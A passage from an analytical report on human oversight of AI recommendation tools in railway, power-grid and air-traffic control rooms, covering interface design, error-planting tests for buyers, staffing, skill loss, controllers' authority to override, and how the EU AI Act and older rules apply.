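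Those clicks would also provide a record that most control rooms lack. The German railway cannot tell how many of the 7,183 followed recommendations its dispatchers would have thought of anyway. If each dispatcher's first choice were recorded, analysts could count how often the advice changed it and judge whether the change was for the better. Regular practice in forming plans might also slow the loss of skill that Marot and colleagues warned about in their 2020 description of a grid assistant.

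### Showing what automation will do next

A preview matters more for software that acts unless stopped than for software that only advises. Controllers who can't see the next action have to guess whether to step in, as British signallers do with Automatic Route Setting. A preview could show the next route a minute ahead, with a button to hold it.

The software could highlight the cases in which it plans to change the timetabled order of trains. A list of every coming route would give the signaller more to read, and nearly all of it would be routine. If the software sets 100 routes an hour and changes the order of four pairs of trains, the signaller has four decisions to check. The highlights would not reveal cases where the software wrongly keeps to the timetable, so the full list should still be available.

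*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a timeline of expected grid congestion from the present to 48 hours ahead. The researchers developed the idea after two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked. Once the operator adopts a plan, the software keeps testing it against new forecasts and shows an alert when the plan no longer works well. Without the alert, the operator may go on trusting a plan made the evening before even though the weather has changed.

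The design would also let operators respond to the plans GridOptions offers, which they currently can't do. An operator could fix the arrangement of one substation and ask for the best plan that includes it. When a line has just failed, the operator could limit the search to one region and get a result in under five minutes. This would help when an operator has information that the software lacks, such as that a switch is stuck. Koster and colleagues present only a design, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps operators make better decisions.

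### Tests a buyer should demand

No study has shown that any of these designs helps controllers catch bad advice at work, so a buyer needs to test a design before relying on it. The test should measure whether controllers can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, which is the definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis use. Accuracy figures from the supplier and ratings of usability and trust are not enough. The test requires giving the buyer's own controllers some wrong advice in a simulator.

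| Test | How to run it | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Mix a few wrong recommendations with many sound ones | Controllers make mistakes they would avoid without the tool |
| Missing warnings | Suppress a few true alerts | They overlook problems they usually find by hand |
| Stale data | Freeze one data feed while the rest of the screen keeps updating | Nobody notices before acting on the advice |
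| Heavy workload | Repeat the tests during a simulated evening peak, with telephone calls | They catch far fewer errors than in a quiet hour |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Combine closures that the tool has never met | Its stated confidence stays high |
| Sudden loss | Switch the tool off in the middle of a problem | They cannot take over before the deadline |

The planted errors should include wrong data, a wrong forecast and a wrong objective, because a design may expose one and hide another. A table of options might help operators spot a wrong objective but not a wrong forecast. In some runs of the stale-data test, the tool and the operator's own checking software should both receive the frozen feed, as could happen with a faulty state estimator.

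Each controller should also work through comparable problems without the tool. Otherwise the buyer can't tell which mistakes the advice caused, because people also make mistakes without it. One of the ten pilots who only sketched routes still chose the bad route. The problems should differ between the two runs, or controllers will remember the answers, as the ACAT participant once did. Half the controllers should start with the tool and half without it.

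The share of wrong advice has to be realistic. If half of it is wrong, as in the house-price experiment, controllers will become suspicious and catch more errors than they would at work. Suppose the real share is 2% and the buyer wants 40 planted errors. The test then needs 2,000 recommendations. At 60 an hour, that takes about 33 hours of simulation, or just over four hours for each of eight controllers. The buyer can't test a day-ahead planner at its normal pace, because it produces only one set of plans an evening. The buyer would have to accept a higher share of errors and expect controllers to catch fewer of them at work than in the test.

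Controllers should know that some advice may be wrong, but not how much of it or when. The Swedish controllers who had heard that the advice would always keep aircraft apart had little reason to refuse it.

The results should show separately how often controllers accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* recommends. If 98% of the advice is right, a controller who accepts all of it will be right 98% of the time but catch no errors. The buyer can put both figures and its own costs into the earlier inequality to see whether checking is worthwhile.

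Even 40 errors give only a rough estimate of how often controllers catch errors. If they catch 30, the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. If they catch all 40, they might still miss up to about 7% in the long run. These margins are wider if a few people account for most of the misses. Rare disasters need separate scenarios, because a random sample of ordinary errors will probably contain none.

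A software update or retraining can move the AI's errors to places where controllers have learned not to look. The buyer should therefore keep some planted errors that neither the supplier nor the controllers have seen, and test with them after each major change.

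## What must employers and the law provide for an override to be possible?

A controller who spots every planted error in a simulator may still be unable to override the software at work. There may be too few people on shift, the controller may last have worked without the tool a year ago, or a manager may treat every rejection as a mistake. Only the employer can fix these problems. The law can require it to, but the strictest rules in the EU's AI Act probably don't cover many of the tools described so far.

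### Enough people for the worst hour

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reported in 2004 that one Swiss controller was working two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning, and the main telephone system was down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by telephone. The Swiss controller told one crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision, and they obeyed although their on-board device was signalling a climb. The software was conventional, and a rule about overriding it would not have helped the controller because his attention was on the other desk.

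When software works well, employers are tempted to run a control room with fewer people. Suppose two desks each involve 15 minutes of work in a normal hour and 40 in a disrupted one. Merging them looks efficient in a normal hour, when one controller has 30 minutes of work, but a disrupted hour would bring 80 minutes of work, which one person can't do. In the British simulator study, workload with ARS doubled when a platform closed. The quiet time that observers recorded among signallers is therefore partly spare capacity for disruptions.

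The employer can use someone doing other work nearby as the reserve instead of keeping a second person at the screens all day. The reserve must be able to reach the desk, understand the situation and act before the Last Time To Decide.

Everyone also has to know who is checking what. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight as a deliberate activity, which an employer must assign to particular people and train them to do. When Faas and colleagues asked participants what they needed, the main answers included a clear understanding of their responsibilities and contact with others doing the same job. The participants were not controllers, but clearer responsibilities might also have helped in Ohio, where nobody was assigned to combine the callers' reports.

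### Less practice at harder problems

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators learned to deal with hard cases by dealing with many easier ones, which the software now handles. They also know less about the system's state when an emergency begins, because they have been watching it instead of running it. As automation improves, failures become rarer and operators get less practice at handling them, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

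In a hypothetical example, a dispatcher works 200 shifts a year and resolves 20 conflicts a shift, or 4,000 a year. If software takes over 95% of them, the dispatcher resolves 200 a year, probably the most difficult ones. Working one shift a month without the software would give the dispatcher 240 conflicts a year to resolve on those shifts, more than doubling the practice.

Few studies have directly measured skill loss among controllers. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for control rooms, where nearly all the work consists of such tasks.

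Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about AI in particular, from Polish clinics that had introduced it to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

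London's ambulance controllers coped when their computer crashed, but they had gone back to working on paper a week earlier. Staff who had not worked on paper for two years might have done much worse.

Simulators can let operators practise handling failures that nobody would cause on a real network. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend substantial investment in simulation and exercises for people who oversee AI in critical infrastructure, because stress and too much information impair judgement in a crisis. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the real system by hand for a short time each shift. Trains may run later when dispatchers work without the tool's advice, but a fair test of the German tool would require hiding its advice on randomly chosen days anyway, and this would also give dispatchers regular practice.

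### Networks that nobody can run by hand

Practice can't solve the problem if the work is beyond any person. For example, Sharma and Pursiainen note that people are physically too slow to balance a grid within milliseconds. Training wouldn't let the engineers in Britain's control room find the best balancing actions by hand, either. Bainbridge also anticipated that if a computer makes decisions because people can't make them well enough, a person watching it will often be unable to tell whether a decision is right.

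The fallback then has to be a smaller or less efficient service. A railway can cancel trains and apply "first come, first served" to the rest. A grid operator can hold more reserve and leave wider margins on its lines. In an invented example, an air traffic controller can handle 40 aircraft an hour with a tool and 28 without it, and each aircraft spends 15 minutes in the sector. At full capacity, ten aircraft are in the sector, but without the tool the controller can manage only seven. Keeping later flights on the ground does not remove the three extra aircraft already in the air. The employer therefore has to accept fewer aircraft in normal operation or have a second controller ready.

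People can also oversee fast software without approving each action. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve the software's actions, and one "on the loop", who can interrupt them. They recommend having a human in the loop when restoring service after a failure, where a mistake could do great harm, and on the loop during steady operation. A human "in command" sets the software's goals and limits. For an autopilot like Swissgrid's, one such limit could be how much energy it may buy in a quarter of an hour without an operator's approval.

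*Keeping an Eye on AI* adds a slower kind of oversight, in which specialists look for patterns over days or weeks and can redesign or retrain the system. They are better placed than controllers to notice that the system is pursuing the wrong objective. But the employer has to give someone that job and the power to change the settings.

### Authority to refuse, and protection afterwards

At Marshall, the night operator suspected a leak, but a shift lead and an analyst told him to keep pumping. To prevent this, an employer should let any single controller stop the pumps without permission, and should require the agreement of someone who has checked independent evidence before they are restarted after an alarm. On a power grid, disconnecting customers is itself harmful, so the rule would need a clear trigger, such as an overload that the other available remedies won't clear.

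Controllers also need to know that they won't be punished for using this authority. Publishing how often they skip the advice can discourage justified overrides, and so can managers who ask for an explanation only when someone departs from it. After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines. It also recommended that regulators state publicly that such action is not a sign of operator failure. Without that protection, an operator who prevents a blackout by cutting off a city faces angry customers and can't point to the blackout as justification, because it never happened.

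European aviation has a general version of this principle, called "just culture", in Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 on incident reporting. Under it, front-line staff should not face punishment for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and deliberate violations are not protected. The same protection should cover controllers who follow advice that turns out to be wrong. If an employer forgives only overrides, controllers have a reason to override whenever they are in doubt, while forgiving only compliance gives them a reason to accept all advice.

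### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

The EU's AI Act imposes its main oversight duties only on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 mostly requires the maker to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 14 names automation bias as a danger, particularly in systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions.

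Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a risk. It must keep the system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected workers before introducing a high-risk system at work. Sharma and Pursiainen note that none of these requirements forbids fully automated operation.

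| What a controller needs | What the AI Act provides for high-risk systems | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time and colleagues | "Necessary support" from the employer | How many people, and how much time per decision |
| Practice | Trained and competent overseers | Whether they practise without the tool |
| A fallback | Robust design, which may include backup plans | Whether staff can keep the network running |
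| Authority | The ability to disregard, reverse or stop the system | Who bears the cost of doing so |
| Protection from blame | Nothing specific in Articles 14 and 26 | Left to employers and other laws |

An employer could satisfy a narrow reading of these articles by providing a trained controller and a working stop button, even if the controller received far too many recommendations to check. A regulator that took the word "effectively" seriously would ask for evidence that oversight works, such as the results of tests that plant errors in the AI's advice at realistic workloads.

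### Is an advisory optimiser a safety component?

These duties apply only if the tool is an AI system. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably includes British ARS. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some conventional optimisation, so a dispatching tool marketed as AI may not count as AI under the Act.

The next test is whether the system is on the Act's high-risk list, Annex III. The infrastructure entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A separate, broader entry for emergency services covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching crews, whether or not it is a safety component. Tools like the cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen and the Swedish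 risk scores therefore appear to be high-risk even though they only advise.

Whether a grid tool is high-risk depends on whether it is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this term narrowly for infrastructure. The system itself must directly protect the infrastructure from events that would injure people or damage property. Software that only informs staff or improves efficiency does not count, and assessors should consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. The user must also be an organisation that its government has formally designated as critical, so the same software could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

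The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how hard it is to apply this test.

| AI system for a power grid | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies for a human operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage so that operators can switch loads | Not high-risk |
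| Forecasts energy consumption and gives recommendations as an assistant | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand under human supervision | Not high-risk |

The first two descriptions could fit the same product. The Commission also accepts that a bad imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but considers the link to any harm too indirect.

The draft's reasoning about outage warnings has a more serious gap. Operators may take silence from a warning system to mean that the grid is safe, as they did in Ohio. The Commission points out that if the software wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created", but that covers only false alarms. The draft treats such warnings as one precaution among several, which is a fair argument only if operators keep using the others.

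On this approach, a switching planner like GridOptions is probably not high-risk, because an operator chooses the plan and protection relays guard the equipment. But relays can't rule out a blackout, and the Act's preamble also mentions serious disruption to society and the economy. There would be a much stronger case for classing software as a safety component if it switched lines by itself to prevent dangerous overloads. The draft could therefore leave most recommendation tools for the grid out of the high-risk category, even though Article 14's warning about automation bias is specifically about recommendations.

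The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. According to its preamble, published in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or automation are not safety components. But any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one, even if it is used only for those purposes.

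This second rule makes it harder for a supplier to avoid the duties by calling an overload-prevention tool a cost optimiser. It also strengthens the case that GridOptions is high-risk, because a missed N-1 problem can contribute to a blackout, and blackouts endanger people. However, a blackout would also require another failure, and the operator and other safeguards could still prevent it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) predate the amendment and acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

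### Why railways and air traffic follow another route

The infrastructure entry in Annex III includes road traffic but not rail or aviation, so Lefebvre Renard and colleagues' claim that many railway applications are high-risk is too broad for dispatching. A railway system can become high-risk through Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two conditions for this. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an independent body. Their railway example is AI on board a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments.

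A tool like ADA-PMB probably meets neither condition, because the interlocking would still refuse an unsafe route if the tool gave bad advice.

Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly even to a high-risk railway system. Rail interoperability law is listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the amended Act apply to products covered by that section. EU lawmakers instead told the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for railways. Those requirements include human oversight by design, but not the duties that Article 26 places on employers. A railway must still assess the risks of significant changes under existing safety law, and that assessment could cover the loss of a dispatching tool.

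Aviation works similarly. As adopted in 2024, Section B listed the main aviation safety law only in connection with drones, so ground software for air traffic controllers depends on rules made under that law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) again requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the high-risk requirements into account. This lets specialists adapt the requirements to the work, but controllers gain no new right from the requirements until the specialists do.

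One general duty covers AI systems that are not high-risk. Under the amendment, companies that make or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the staff's experience and the setting where the AI is used. They don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A short course on how a dispatching tool works might be enough to comply, even if the course never showed dispatchers an example of a wrong recommendation.

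### The duties start late, and older systems may escape them

The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk AI, which covers makers' quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

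High-risk infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Those used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption is reasonable for a stable product that an operator has run safely for years, but it gives employers a reason to install a tool before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards. A learned policy raises a further difficulty, because retraining could change its behaviour without anyone redesigning its screens or its purpose.

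### Rules that already cover the people

Older rules often do more than the AI Act to ensure a competent person is at the desk. NERC's mandatory standards require North American companies to staff real-time grid desks with certified operators. A company that runs a transmission grid must act to keep its area reliable, and others must obey its operating instructions unless that would be impossible, unsafe or illegal. Its control-room operators must also have authority to approve planned maintenance of their monitoring and analysis tools. This guards against technicians disabling an alarm system without the operators' knowledge, though it would not have prevented the unplanned failure in Ohio.

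The standards also require backup facilities that can take over within two hours of losing a control centre, and a yearly test of them. London's ambulance service lacked this kind of tested fallback. But the test mainly covers a move to other computers, which may run the same recommendation software, with the same error.

European grid operators have comparable protection under Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, which contains the N-1 rule. It requires each TSO to train and certify the employees who operate its grid in real time, and to continue their training afterwards, whether or not their software counts as high-risk AI.

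A 2024 Federal Railroad Administration rule requires American railroads to test train dispatchers' knowledge and skills before certifying them. Each certificate lasts at most three years. A railroad can revoke it for certain serious rule violations, but not if an intervening cause prevented the dispatcher from complying. Bad information from a dispatching tool might sometimes be such a cause. Certification doesn't ensure that a dispatcher has a manageable number of trains.

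European air traffic controllers need a licence and regular refresher training, which includes abnormal and emergency situations. A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, classifies machine learning systems by how much authority the user keeps, from tools that support a decision to software that acts with little or no human control. Such a scale would help a control room notice that it needs new training and procedures when a tool that only gave advice starts to act on its own. The paper is guidance and does not approve any tool.

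In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff may lose manual skills by relying on AI, and recommend keeping people responsible for decisions and providing a safe way to operate when the AI fails. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. Companies don't have to follow this guidance, although it comes closer to a controller's practical needs than most of the binding rules.

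None of the binding rules discussed here specifies how often a controller must practise without a recommendation tool. Regulators could add such a requirement to existing certification without first deciding whether each tool is AI. For example, they could require every grid operator to handle one simulated emergency a year with the recommendations switched off and another with some of them wrong.

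### Responsibility without the means

A duty to oversee software may leave controllers worse off if it makes them responsible for errors they could not have caught. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot do so. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The person takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

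Ben Green raised a related objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, Green argued that people often can't do the checking the policies require, and that requiring it anyway can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it. Government officials usually have more time to decide than controllers do, so the objection is probably stronger in a control room.

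Article 26 of the AI Act provides part of what an override requires. It places duties on the organisation using the system, so a company that gives a controller no time or authority to override it may itself be breaking the law. Without such a duty, the employer could leave out the stop button. But employment law and criminal law still apply to individuals, and after an accident the log may show only that a controller pressed "accept". A lawyer could present that click as a considered decision even if the controller had only three seconds to decide.

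Courts sometimes hold people other than the controller on duty responsible. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers and employees of the air traffic control company over the Überlingen collision and acquitted four others. Investigators could establish what had happened because the company's practices showed how it handled staffing. It is harder to tell afterwards whether a controller reviewing AI advice was overloaded, so the log should record how many recommendations were waiting, how long the controller had for each and which other tasks were open.

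An employer that wants to rely on a controller's click to approve the software's advice should have to show that a trained person could have made a real check in the time available. If the employer can't show this, it should treat the software as acting alone. It would then have to limit what the software may do, make someone other than the controller responsible for those limits, and keep a protective system that works even if nobody notices a mistake.
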